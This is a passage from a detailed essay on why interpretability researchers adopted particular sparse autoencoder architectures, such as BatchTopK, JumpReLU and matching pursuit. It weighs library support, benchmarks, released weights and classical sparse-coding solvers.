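One possibility is that the library's developers recommended BatchTopK. In *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*, Karvonen called it a good default for *dictionary_learning*. He also listed Matryoshka among the available types and mentioned a recent clean-up of the code, so he probably wrote this in early 2025.

His "default" was only advice, because the library requires users to name the type of autoencoder to train. The example script in the manual uses the L1 version. *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations* (Marks, Karvonen and Mueller) walks through that script, so a beginner who copied it would have trained an L1 autoencoder on Pythia-70M.

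SAELens was similar. In July 2025 the guide by Decode Research described JumpReLU as state of the art, but the library still trained L1 by default. By April 2026 the guide carried a warning that L1 was a "legacy architecture", but the first sample run on the same page still used it.

The example scripts in both libraries used L1. According to Chanin's post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most practitioners were nevertheless using BatchTopK by 2025. This is one maintainer's impression, but he was well placed to form it. If he is right, many people changed the setting on purpose, which counts against the idea that they used whatever was easiest to run.

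They may still have changed it because Karvonen or someone like him told them to. But Karvonen had helped run SAEBench, where BatchTopK did well on reconstruction, so a student who followed his advice without reading any paper would still have been acting indirectly on a published comparison. Release dates can't separate the influence of personal advice from that of published results, but interviews or a survey might.

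SAELens began giving similar advice on 8 October 2025, when version 6.13.1 added tips on which architecture to use (SAELens *Releases*, 2025). By April 2026, Decode Research had labelled BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka as state of the art, and L1, TopK and gated as legacy. The older guide had suggested gated autoencoders to anyone whose JumpReLU training converged too slowly, but the newer one advises against them for most purposes.

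The published comparisons support the "legacy" label more clearly for L1 than for TopK. The library can still train TopK autoencoders, so missing code won't be the reason if people stop using them.

### Downloads, stars and copied code

The available usage figures cover whole libraries and don't distinguish between architectures. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*, a package index, has numbers from about 20 April 2025:

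| Library | Downloads in the previous month | GitHub stars | Published versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens | 16,800 | 313 | 132 |
| *dictionary_learning* | 194 | 253 | 1 |

SAELens had nearly 90 times as many downloads as *dictionary_learning*, but only about a quarter more stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. The download figures probably exaggerate the difference in popularity. Automated tests and mirror sites also download packages, and SAELens had more for them to download, with 132 versions. *dictionary_learning* had been available as a package for only two months. Before that, Marks and Mueller told users to download the repository and include it in their own projects, and the package count doesn't include those downloads.

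*sae for vlm*, a research repository on models that process both images and text, contains a full copy of *dictionary_learning*, with training code for L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The Matryoshka file has the misspelling "matroyshka", which the library's developers corrected by February 2025, so the researchers probably copied an early version. Copying the folder gave them every architecture at once, so the file list alone doesn't show which one they chose.

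A model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models, is more specific. *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* describes a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents, trained in July 2026 on about 100 million tokens using *dictionary_learning* and a "Karvonen-matched recipe". The library and its developer's settings clearly shaped this work, a year and a half after the first numbered release. The card wrongly credits the library to EleutherAI, so a search by developer would miss this case. Two examples can't show how common either practice is.

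Bloom and Chanin point out that Hugging Face lists autoencoders under a "saelens" tag, and those trained with SAELens come with a file of their training settings. Someone could use these files to count the autoencoders of each architecture by month, before and after SAELens added that architecture. The count would miss most people who used *dictionary_learning*, which had BatchTopK before SAELens did.

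### Trained autoencoders that others could download

Researchers can also use an architecture without training it themselves. SAELens could load OpenAI's TopK autoencoders from 31 July 2024 and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection of JumpReLU autoencoders from 5 August, according to the changelog copy in Safety's *Sae-lens*. Users could therefore load TopK autoencoders 111 days before they could train them in the same library, and JumpReLU autoencoders 90 days before. Google DeepMind had already given early access to some of its weights on 19 July, when it announced the JumpReLU paper in *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs* (2024).

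The maintainers of SAELens expect most users to load trained autoencoders rather than train their own. The quick-start example on the library's home page loads one from Gemma Scope, so a newcomer's first autoencoder is likely to use JumpReLU. The newcomer may have no opinion on activation functions and may have ended up with JumpReLU by choosing to study Gemma 2 or just following the example.

Google DeepMind's released weights could explain why JumpReLU autoencoders were prominent in research even though, in Chanin's experience, few people trained them. The weights also explain JumpReLU's early spread better than library support does, because they came first. The library still helped by making the weights easy to load, but Google DeepMind chose the architecture.

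Released weights explain less about why researchers adopted BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The first large sets for these architectures came from SAEBench, which offered 36 autoencoders per architecture but covered only one layer in each of its two models. Those sets are well suited to comparing architectures but of limited use for following a computation through all the layers of a model.

### Developers who also wrote the benchmark

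SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues) has 15 authors, at least five of whom had also worked on one of the two libraries. Karvonen and Marks worked on *dictionary_learning*, and Bloom, Tigges and Chanin worked on SAELens. Chanin also packaged the first numbered release of *dictionary_learning*. The libraries also share code. Five days after SAELens's developers added Matryoshka training, they changed it to match the version in *dictionary_learning*.

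People who build tools for a small field tend to be the ones who test its methods, and there is nothing improper about that. *dictionary_learning* even includes a script that runs SAEBench on any autoencoder a user has trained. But this overlap means that code and evidence often arrived together. Within about three months, Karvonen contributed the Matryoshka training code, co-wrote the Matryoshka paper and led the benchmark in which Matryoshka did best on several tests. If outsiders took up Matryoshka in the spring of 2025, we can't tell from the dates alone whether the code or the results persuaded them.

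Maintainers may also add an architecture to a library because it is already popular, since they hear users' requests and read the same papers. This is the most natural explanation for why SAELens added BatchTopK. If it is correct, use would rise around the release date even if the release had no effect.

Maintainers sometimes add a method they expect few people to want. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, a SAELens developer announced support for autoencoders that replace the usual encoder with a classical solver, and the guide had instructions for them by April 2026. The guide recommends them mainly to researchers who study new architectures and advises everyone else not to choose them first. Since demand and official advice did little to promote this method, any rise in its use after the release would be better evidence than the history of BatchTopK that ready code affects adoption.

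## Cases where code and evidence pointed different ways

Code and favourable results usually appeared together, so their effects are hard to separate. Three methods of training a separate threshold for each latent were less typical. Anthropic's had neither code nor benchmarks, Google DeepMind's had both but attracted few users, and Glen Taggart's ProLU had code but ranked poorly.

### Anthropic's revised JumpReLU training

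In January 2025 Anthropic described how its interpretability team now trained sparse autoencoders. The encoder follows the same JumpReLU rule as Google DeepMind's, but the loss is different:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,f_i\,\|d_i\|_2\big) + \lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's column in the decoder, $\theta_i$ is its threshold, and $c$ is 4.

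Google DeepMind's penalty counts the active latents. It can move the thresholds but gives the other parameters no gradient, so only the reconstruction loss trains them. The tanh penalty approximates the same count but has a slope, because tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. With a decoder column of length 1, latent values of 0.1, 0.5 and 3 receive penalties of 0.38, 0.96 and almost exactly 1. Weakening a strong latent therefore barely reduces the penalty, which avoids most shrinkage, while the gradient pushes weak latents strongly towards zero. This gradient reaches the encoder and decoder as well as the threshold.

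Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues had tried this kind of penalty in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*, but the team later dropped it because of an interpretability problem. In January 2025 the team did not say whether that problem remained.

The third term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, penalizes latents that don't fire. Anthropic found it very helpful for reducing dead latents. Its weight is only 0.000003, compared with 10 to 20 for the tanh term, because almost every latent is inactive on almost every token.

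Anthropic offered the recipe as a starting point for outside groups and said it had not extensively tested each choice. It gave no sample code, and the written description left room for error:

- The team defines $t$ as the logarithm of the threshold and starts it at 0.1. Read literally, that is a threshold of about 1.1. In the sample settings that Decode Research gives for this method in SAELens, the threshold itself starts at 0.1.
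- The printed pre-act loss uses $f_i$, which is already zero for an inactive latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the pre-activation instead, so that the loss also trains the encoder.
- Anthropic had to correct the range of the decoder's starting weights from $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304, the first version was 48 times too small.

A short script would have settled all three.

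David Chanin, who later added the method to SAELens, attributed its cool reception to the missing code and benchmarks, the lack of a theoretical justification, and the popularity of BatchTopK. This case alone therefore can't show how much the missing code mattered.

An earlier Anthropic update, which gave other training advice in April 2024, allows a partial comparison. By July, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had adopted its way of initialising the encoder, its gradual increase of the penalty and, for one set of gated autoencoders, its reweighted L1 penalty. The informal write-up evidently did not stop them. But each of those changes takes only a few lines to add to an existing script, and Google DeepMind had its own training code. The January recipe was a whole package of settings, and by then many outsiders had a satisfactory alternative in BatchTopK. This suggests that the work of implementing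 a method affects whether researchers adopt it, though the two updates differ in too many ways to prove it.

### What happened once the revised method had code

Chanin implemented the method because he and Garriga-Alonso needed JumpReLU autoencoders to compare with BatchTopK. They first tried it on their 50-feature toy model, in which the true L0 is 11. The trained autoencoders had an L0 close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, which is useful because nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. But Chanin noted that L1 autoencoders settle on the correct L0 even more consistently in such toy models.

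Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined the trained thresholds to explain why JumpReLU outperformed BatchTopK in sparse probing at high L0. The JumpReLU thresholds became more varied as L0 rose, which is consistent with each latent learning its own cut-off. BatchTopK has a single cut-off, and no gradient adjusts it directly during training.

These experiments compare the revised JumpReLU method with BatchTopK, but not with the original JumpReLU method. The claim that the revision trains more easily rests mainly on Chanin's experience. He reported that L0 responded when he changed the penalty, as it does in L1 training, and that he had never got the original method to work on a toy model. He and Garriga-Alonso also departed from Anthropic's recipe by bringing the penalty to full strength within 100 million tokens, instead of raising it throughout training, and by leaving out the final learning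 rate decay.

There is little evidence on whether use grew afterwards. Decode Research now supports both versions in SAELens, but its guide is less positive about Anthropic's than Chanin was and still presents BatchTopK as the easy choice. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, a guide to another library, lists JumpReLU and BatchTopK as common choices in modern autoencoders but does not distinguish between ways of training JumpReLU. The settings files for SAELens autoencoders on Hugging Face might show which loss people chose. Even a sharp rise in use would be hard to interpret, because Chanin publicised the code and the favourable results together.

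### Why so few people trained the original JumpReLU

Training, rather than code, seems to have been the obstacle to using Google DeepMind's original method. Chanin found that it needed about 2 billion tokens and looked broken for much of the run, because L0 hardly fell and raising the penalty seemed to do nothing until more than a billion tokens had passed. A student with a budget of 500 million tokens would have given up well before seeing the penalty work.

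Some of this slowness follows from the original settings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the logarithm of each threshold with a learning rate of 0.00007, so a typical step changes a threshold by about 0.007%. Raising a threshold tenfold would take about 33,000 such steps, or 135 million tokens at their batch size, if every step went in the same direction, and longer with noisy gradients. Google DeepMind checked that its autoencoders had converged by the end of their 8 billion training tokens, so a slow start did them relatively little harm.

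But other researchers had less trouble with JumpReLU than Chanin did. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda reached the L0 values they wanted on 1 billion tokens by changing the penalty, and in SAEBench JumpReLU came third of seven on reconstruction after 500 million tokens. Both results would be unlikely if the penalty generally had no effect during the first billion tokens. Neither team trained with SAELens, so Chanin's trouble may have come as much from that library as from JumpReLU.

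This also affects how much weight to give Chanin's testimony. As a maintainer, he is likely to hear about SAELens users' problems but less likely to hear from people who train successfully with other code. He also gave this account while announcing a feature he had added. He described the difficulty as his own experience and said he suspected it had affected JumpReLU's popularity. His account is good evidence that an expert could struggle with the method, but weaker evidence about how many people avoided it for that reason.

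### The same bandwidth at a different scale

SAELens originally used Google DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001 for the window around each threshold. The effect of a bandwidth depends on the size of the activations, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind scaled to a mean squared length of 1. For JumpReLU in SAELens, Decode Research recommends scaling activations to match Anthropic's set-up, where the average length is $\sqrt{n}$ for activations with $n$ dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B that length is 48, so a bandwidth of 0.001 gives a window 48 times narrower relative to the activations than in Google DeepMind's set-up.

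| Settings | Typical activation length | Bandwidth | Bandwidth divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's paper | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| SAELens before version 6 | 48 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| SAELens version 6 | 48 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Later SAELens sample for the original loss | 48 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Anthropic's revised method | 48 | 2 | 0.04 |

The last column is approximate, because the set-ups also scale their weights differently. Still, version 6 of SAELens raised the bandwidth to 0.05, which almost exactly matches Google DeepMind's effective setting. In earlier versions, a user who followed the advice on scaling would have had about one forty-eighth as many pre-activations inside each window, which would have made the gradient for the thresholds much noisier. That could produce the unresponsive training that Chanin described, though he did not say which bandwidth he had used.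 If so, part of JumpReLU's reputation came from a bandwidth that the SAELens developers had copied correctly from the paper.

Users would still have had to do some tuning with a better default. In a forum comment, Rajamanoharan noted that a fixed bandwidth can be too wide for some latents, and that adapting it during training would first require a reliable method. Decode Research still tells users of the original loss to try a larger bandwidth if L0 has not fallen.

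Anthropic's window is also about 40 times wider than Google DeepMind's after conversion. That width may contribute more to the revised method's ease of use than the tanh penalty or the extra gradients do. If so, SAELens users could have had much of the benefit earlier by changing one number. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes these parts one at a time.

### ProLU and the ranking that ended its chances

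Taggart (2024), in *ProLU*, published a thresholded activation function that April, with a PyTorch implementation in the post itself. It takes a pre-activation $m$ and a learned offset $b$:

$$\mathrm{ProLU}(m, b) = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m > 0 \text{ and } m + b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $b = -0.4$, a pre-activation of 0.5 passes through unchanged and one of 0.3 becomes zero, as they would under JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4.

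The difference is in the training. Taggart kept the L1 penalty and, like Google DeepMind after him, invented a gradient for the threshold. In one of his two versions, an active latent passes a gradient of $m$ to its offset and $1 + m$ to its pre-activation, and an inactive latent passes none. The 0.5 in the example would therefore affect the threshold, but a pre-activation of 0.39, just below the cut-off, would not. Google DeepMind's window includes pre-activations on both sides of the cut-off.

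Taggart trained 108 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using about 400 million tokens for each. In *ProLU* he reports that, at a given L0, his function preserved the model's predictions better than ReLU did with either an L1 or a square-root penalty. He said he did not fully understand why his gradients worked, and suggested that they might happen to point towards a lower L0.

In OpenAI's test that June, ProLU improved on L1 but trailed TopK, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues left it out of their JumpReLU comparison. This sensibly saved computing time but assumed the result would hold in their own set-up. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had described ProLU and JumpReLU as the same function. In July, when trained with a different penalty and a different invented gradient, that function matched or slightly beat TopK. OpenAI's test had covered only one way of training the thresholds,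 but readers could easily have mistaken its result for one about thresholds in general.

In the comments on *ProLU*, Taggart recalled that using the invented gradient for the offset alone had worked significantly worse than using it for the pre-activation too. Google DeepMind used its own invented gradient for the thresholds alone. Anthropic later let its gradient reach all the parameters, and Chanin found that method much easier to train. The invented gradients differ, so the agreement between Taggart and Anthropic may be a coincidence. A direct comparison between the two training methods might have been informative.

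ProLU does not seem to have been added to either main library. It is missing from the architectures listed for *dictionary_learning* by Marks and colleagues, from the training files copied into *sae for vlm*, and from both SAELens guides. It continued to appear mainly in the literature, where *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes it alongside the gated and TopK versions.

Lack of library support is a poor explanation for ProLU's low adoption. When OpenAI published its ranking, SAELens could not train TopK or JumpReLU autoencoders either, and anyone who wanted ProLU could copy the code from Taggart's post. ProLU's poor ranking probably hurt adoption more. After July there was little reason to add ProLU, because JumpReLU offered the same function with better published results. JumpReLU also had the backing of a large laboratory and a big collection of trained autoencoders,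 so it is impossible to say how ProLU would have fared on its results alone.

### Bugs and diverging versions

Even when a library offers an architecture, its users may not get what the paper describes. According to the changelog in Safety's *Sae-lens*, the SAELens developers found within a week of their early fix to JumpReLU that an option for scaling by the decoder's norms was not reaching the autoencoder during training. They fixed this and then added a test to check that every setting reaches the autoencoder. Before the fix, a user who switched the option on could have concluded that it made no difference. The changelog is too brief to show whether either bug distorted anyone's published results.

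For its first five days, the Matryoshka code in SAELens also differed from the code in *dictionary_learning*. The release note does not describe the difference, and probably few people trained an autoencoder in that time. Differences between research groups' code can last much longer. For example, different auxiliary losses may have contributed to Matryoshka's opposite rankings on the *SynthSAEBench* data. Papers that report results for "Matryoshka" can therefore be based on different training code.

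A bug can also make a method look better than it is. Anthropic proposed "ghost grads" to deal with latents that stop firing, and later found a bug in the code. In the update that included the note by Jermyn and colleagues, the team reported that removing the bug made the training loss worse. The team also reported that ghost grads had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. An outsider who correctly implemented the technique from its description could therefore have got worse results than Anthropic did.

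## Classical sparse coding solvers, before and after someone implemented them

Classical solvers search for a sparse code for each activation separately, whereas the encoders compared so far compute one in a single pass. Signal-processing researchers developed the main solvers long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model, so these solvers are the most obvious candidates for good methods that interpretability researchers neglected for lack of an implementation. Several groups have written implementations since 2024, and their results show some of what the field had been missing.

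### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, builds a code one dictionary column at a time. It keeps track of the residual $r$, the part of the activation that the code does not yet explain, and at the start $r$ is the whole activation. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the inner product of $r$ with every column, and pick the column $d_j$ with the largest.
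2. Use that inner product as the column's weight.
3. Subtract the column's contribution: $r \leftarrow r - \langle r, d_j\rangle d_j$.

It stops after $k$ columns, or once the residual is small enough.

Suppose the dictionary has three columns of length one, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$, and the activation is $4d_1 + d_3 = (4, 1)$.

| Step | Residual | Inner product with $d_1$ | With $d_2$ | With $d_3$ | Choice |
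|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | 4 | 3.8 | 1 | $d_1$, weight 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | $d_3$, weight 1 |

Matching pursuit recovers the correct code in two steps. A TopK rule with $k = 2$, applied once to the inner products in the first row, would keep $d_1$ and $d_2$, although the activation contains no $d_2$. $d_2$ scores 3.8 mostly because it overlaps with $d_1$, and matching pursuit removes the effect of that overlap before it chooses again.

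The algorithm is greedy and never undoes a choice. For the activation $2d_1 + d_3 = (2, 1)$, the first inner products are 2, 2.2 and 1, so it wrongly chooses $d_2$ first. Two variants keep the chosen columns but correct their weights. Orthogonal matching pursuit recomputes the best weights for all the chosen columns after every choice. Gradient pursuit approximates this by moving those weights one step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It reuses inner products it has already computed and needs only matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs.

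### K-SVD

Matching pursuit needs a dictionary to start from. K-SVD, from 2006, learns one by alternating between two stages. In the first it holds the dictionary fixed and finds a code for every activation with a solver such as matching pursuit. In the second it improves the columns one by one. For column $j$, it collects the activations that use the column and subtracts what all the other columns contribute to them:

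$$E_j = X_j - \sum_{i \neq j} d_i f_i$$

Here $X_j$ holds those activations and $f_i$ holds the weights of column $i$ on them. The new $d_j$ is the first singular vector of $E_j$, the single direction that best accounts for it. K-SVD also refits the column's weights, then moves to the next column.

Each update depends on the one before, so the original algorithm is hard to spread over many processors. Finding the singular vectors also takes a lot of computation when there are millions of activations.

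### ISTA, LISTA and the encoder as one step of a solver

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) adjusts all the weights at once. For a fixed dictionary, it minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Df\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$ by repeating one update, written here for weights that cannot be negative:

$$f^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(f^{(t)} + \mu D^\top\big(x - Df^{(t)}\big) - \mu\lambda\Big)$$

The middle term adjusts the weights to reduce the error between the current reconstruction and the activation, with step size $\mu$. The last term lowers every weight by the same amount, and the ReLU sets any negative weights to zero.

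If all the weights start at zero and $\mu = 1$, the first update is

$$f^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(D^\top x - \lambda\big)$$

This is the encoder of an L1 autoencoder, with $D^\top$ as its matrix and $-\lambda$ as its bias. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives this encoder and shows that other penalties lead to the newer activation rules. If the penalty is a fixed $\lambda$ for each active latent, keeping a value $u$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective and setting it to zero adds $u^2/2$. The step therefore keeps values above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ unchanged and sets the rest to zero, as JumpReLU does. A hard limit of $k$ active latents gives TopK.

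A sparse autoencoder also learns its encoder matrix and offset, which partly makes up for stopping after one step. Zhu and colleagues note that an encoder with several steps might produce more accurate codes, and leave the idea to future work.

Gregor and LeCun had built such an encoder in 2010. LISTA, their learned version of ISTA, runs a small fixed number of steps and learns the matrices that each step uses. They trained it to reproduce the codes that the full solver would find. Interpretability researchers could therefore have tried a two-step or five-step encoder from the beginning.

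### How much a single step loses

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code, even when perfect recovery is possible. The paper calls this shortfall the amortisation gap.

The earlier example of red, green and blue arrows shows the reason. When a mixture contains only red and green, a direction perpendicular to green measures the red exactly, because green adds nothing along it. For a mixture of only red and blue, the direction must be perpendicular to blue instead. The encoder has a single row for red, which cannot point in both directions, so the encoder gets the amount of red wrong in at least some mixtures. Matching pursuit and ISTA can adjust their estimate of red to the other colors in the mixture.

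The theorem shows that the gap exists but doesn't give its size. To measure it, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When neither the dictionary nor the codes were known, sparse coding with an iterative solver matched the true codes more than 10% better than an autoencoder. It also learned a dictionary about 10% closer to the true one.

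The solver's advantage was less clear on a real model. One experiment compared three dictionaries of 16,896 columns, each trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small using 406 million tokens. The first had an ordinary L1 encoder, the second had an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and the third used a solver that took 100 steps per batch. A language model then explained 500 latents from each dictionary, and the explanations were scored on how well they predicted new activations. The solver and the ordinary encoder both had median scores of about 0.6, while the encoder with the hidden layer reached 0.83.

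The solver's reconstruction error was 0.070, against 0.061 for the ordinary encoder, but these errors are not comparable because the solver's L0 was only about 19, against 36 for the encoder. O'Neill and colleagues also say they had not optimised the solver for an experiment of this size. The result supports using a slightly deeper encoder more than it supports using a classical solver. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU, so the result does not show how either would compare.

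### Why interpretability researchers passed the solvers over

Researchers often dismissed the classical methods in one sentence of their sparse autoencoder papers. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) called K-SVD and similar methods "not scalable to large language models" and said these methods might not be faithful to the model's internals. They then proposed a new autoencoder without testing either claim.

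The first point was a fair description of the existing code. Earlier fast versions of K-SVD had handled hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples, whereas Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and autoencoders usually train on hundreds of millions of them. Finding out whether the algorithm itself could be scaled up would have taken a good deal of programming.

Matching pursuit has a different problem, which is the amount of computation it needs. Each step computes as many inner products as a full pass through an ordinary encoder, so finding a code with 85 active latents takes roughly 85 times as much computation. Even perfect GPU code would still have to do that arithmetic, and the steps run one after another, which suits GPUs badly. The widely used Python library scikit-learn had an implementation of orthogonal matching pursuit, but it ran only on CPUs.

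Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried one of these solvers, gradient pursuit, in an experiment that Lewis Smith described in the team's 2024 progress update. Smith kept the dictionaries of trained L1 autoencoders but replaced the encoders with the solver. At the same L0, the new reconstructions did clearly less harm to the language model's predictions. The solver did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so it needed a good dictionary to succeed.

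Smith inspected a few latents and saw no obvious difference in how interpretable they were. The solver and the encoder gave similar values to strongly active latents but almost unrelated values to weakly active ones. A reader of Conmy and Nanda's update suggested that the better reconstruction came from uninterpretable adjustments at these low values, and proposed testing this by rounding the low values to zero.

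The team did not go on to learn dictionaries with a classical method. Smith gave two reasons, neither related to missing code. He shared Anthropic's concern that a powerful solver might find features the language model does not use, and he thought the field lacked good ways to compare dictionaries, apart from slow manual analysis. Smith also published pseudocode for matching pursuit and gradient pursuit, each about 20 lines long, and after that anyone could have put a solver on top of a trained dictionary in an afternoon. A fast K-SVD was much more work to write, so the lack of code is a more believable obstacle for that method.

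### K-SVD in eight minutes

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, first posted in 2025, did that larger job. They made four main changes to K-SVD:

- They compute the inner products between all pairs of columns, and between columns and activations, once per batch. Each step of matching pursuit then only has to find the largest number in a list, look up a few values and add two vectors.
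- They update many columns at the same time, one on each processor core, and share the results before starting on the next group. This is no longer exactly K-SVD, but in practice it learned about as fast.
- They find only the first singular vector, from a matrix whose size does not grow with the number of activations.
- They work through the data in batches, as neural network training does.

With 4,096 columns and 20 active per activation, a run on 2.6 million Gemma-2-2B activations took about eight minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimate from a smaller problem that plain K-SVD would have needed more than 30 days. But with 80 active columns instead of 20, each batch took about 60 times as long, which puts a full run of 40 batches at nearly four hours.

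The eight-minute run used a machine with 128 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and adding a modest GPU made it slower. The solvers' poor fit with GPUs was therefore less of a barrier than it had seemed, at least for a dictionary of this size.

In six of SAEBench's tests on Gemma-2-2B, DB-KSVD dictionaries with 4,096 columns beat L1 autoencoders on everything except automated interpretability and one sparse probing result. They were also generally competitive with the newer architectures, again except in automated interpretability. On the image model DINOv2-B, DB-KSVD scored slightly higher than the autoencoder for automated interpretability (0.802 against 0.797) and explained slightly more of the variance, but it did worse at sparse probing (0.893 against 0.932).

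Valentin and colleagues found that some columns in their dictionaries pointed in almost the same direction as another column, and they suspect this overlap caused the low interpretability scores on language models. When they added a Matryoshka structure, which fits small groups of columns first, the overlap fell and the scores rose.

They also suggest that the two methods may score alike, despite their differences, because both are close to the best possible result. If so, researchers lost little by using an encoder that needs little compute. But the later audit found noise in several of these tests, so near ties are weak evidence of a limit. The safer conclusion is that K-SVD was a workable method that researchers dismissed too early, and that nobody has shown it to be better than a good autoencoder.

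Valentin and colleagues' code is public but written in Julia, a language for scientific computing, while the shared interpretability libraries use Python and PyTorch. They concede that their algorithm is more complicated than an autoencoder and harder to implement. A year after the algorithm first appeared, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) still wrote in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that classical dictionary learning fails to scale to millions or billions of tokens. That was out of date for millions, though it may be true for billions. Valentin and colleagues stopped at 2.6 million activations because more data no longer improved their results.

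### Matching pursuit as an encoder

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, a second group (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaced an autoencoder's encoder with a fixed number of matching pursuit steps and trained the dictionary by gradient descent through all of them.

They had reason to expect this to work because earlier research suggested that language models represent a general concept and its more specific versions in perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap. After matching pursuit picks the direction for a general concept, what remains of the activation is perpendicular to that direction, so the next step can pick up the specific concept without interference. An ordinary encoder has to detect both concepts from the original activation.

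Costa and colleagues tested the idea on 20 artificial concepts, 11 general and nine specific. Three of the general concepts had three specific versions each. L1 and BatchTopK autoencoders merged specific concepts with general ones. Matryoshka autoencoders kept the two levels separate but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the relations within them, unless concepts on the same level overlapped heavily.

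On four image models, the matching pursuit autoencoder also explained more variance than the other autoencoders at the same sparsity. On CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one space, standard autoencoders learned mostly separate latents for pictures and for text, whereas many of the matching pursuit latents responded to both. Users can also change the number of active latents after training because additional steps never increase the error, whereas a TopK autoencoder may get worse when $k$ changes. Costa and colleagues said they were not proposing a "superior" architecture, only one that suits a certain kind of structure.

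Chanin then added the method to SAELens and tried it on Gemma-2-2B, training autoencoders with 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens. On a high-end GPU, an ordinary autoencoder took about two hours to train, and a matching pursuit autoencoder took about 24. Without a cap on the number of steps, training could take more than 100 hours. A simpler variant that always takes the same number of steps trained over three times faster than the full version and reconstructed its inputs slightly better. Computing the inner products between dictionary columns in advance, as DB-KSVD does, might speed up training further, but the program would have to recompute them whenever the dictionary changed.

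The matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka ones at the same L0. But they did clearly worse at sparse probing, with either one or 16 latents, and had much more feature absorption. Absorption lowers the error at a given L0, so an encoder may achieve lower error simply through more absorption. Chanin trained only a few autoencoders and did not consider the comparison rigorous, but the differences in absorption were large and went against what the 20-concept experiment had suggested.

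Chanin also wanted to run spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but found them impractically slow because the benchmark's code is written for a fast encoder. Hooker's argument about tools applies here, since a benchmark designed for one kind of method can put others at a disadvantage before anyone sees a score. Little was lost in this case, because Chanin's own audit later advised against using either test.

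*SynthSAEBench* offers an explanation for the poor results, using artificial data. Matching pursuit explained more variance than any other architecture, but it was poor at recovering the true feature directions and detecting when features fired. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same 16,384 features. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other architectures explained less variance, as one would expect, but matching pursuit explained more, even though its match with the true features got worse.

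The solver was evidently reducing the error by using accidental overlap between directions. When thousands of directions share a small space, a thorough search will find some combination that adds up to almost any activation, whether or not the corresponding features are present. A simple encoder cannot search this way, which seems to protect it from this problem. The near-duplicate columns in the DB-KSVD dictionaries suggest a similar risk, and Costa and colleagues found more overlap in matching pursuit dictionaries than in standard ones.

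This somewhat supports Anthropic's 2023 conjecture that a solver might be too strong, though researchers who relied on the conjecture then were partly lucky. The evidence is also stronger for matching pursuit than for solvers in general.

### Dictionaries made of stored activations

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) used matching pursuit to save time. ITDA builds its dictionary without gradient descent. It goes through a sample of activations, reconstructs each one from the current dictionary, and adds the activation itself to the dictionary if the error exceeds a set limit. Every column is therefore a real activation, labeled with the text and token that produced it.

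Building a dictionary this way takes about 1% of the time and data that an autoencoder needs. For GPT-2 Small, it took eight minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an autoencoder. Reconstruction was usually worse, though. On two Pythia models, ITDA reconstructed better than L1 autoencoders but worse than TopK ones, and on Gemma-2-2B it did much worse than the available autoencoders. Leask and colleagues do not suggest replacing autoencoders where good ones already exist.

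The method makes the most sense when training an autoencoder is too expensive. Leask and colleagues built dictionaries for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a single consumer GPU, after collecting a million activations through a separate service. At the time, the largest model with public autoencoders had 27 billion parameters. Researchers can also use the labels to compare two models by counting the columns their dictionaries share. In a test of matching corresponding layers across separately trained copies of GPT-2 Medium, this count was right 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the best earlier method.

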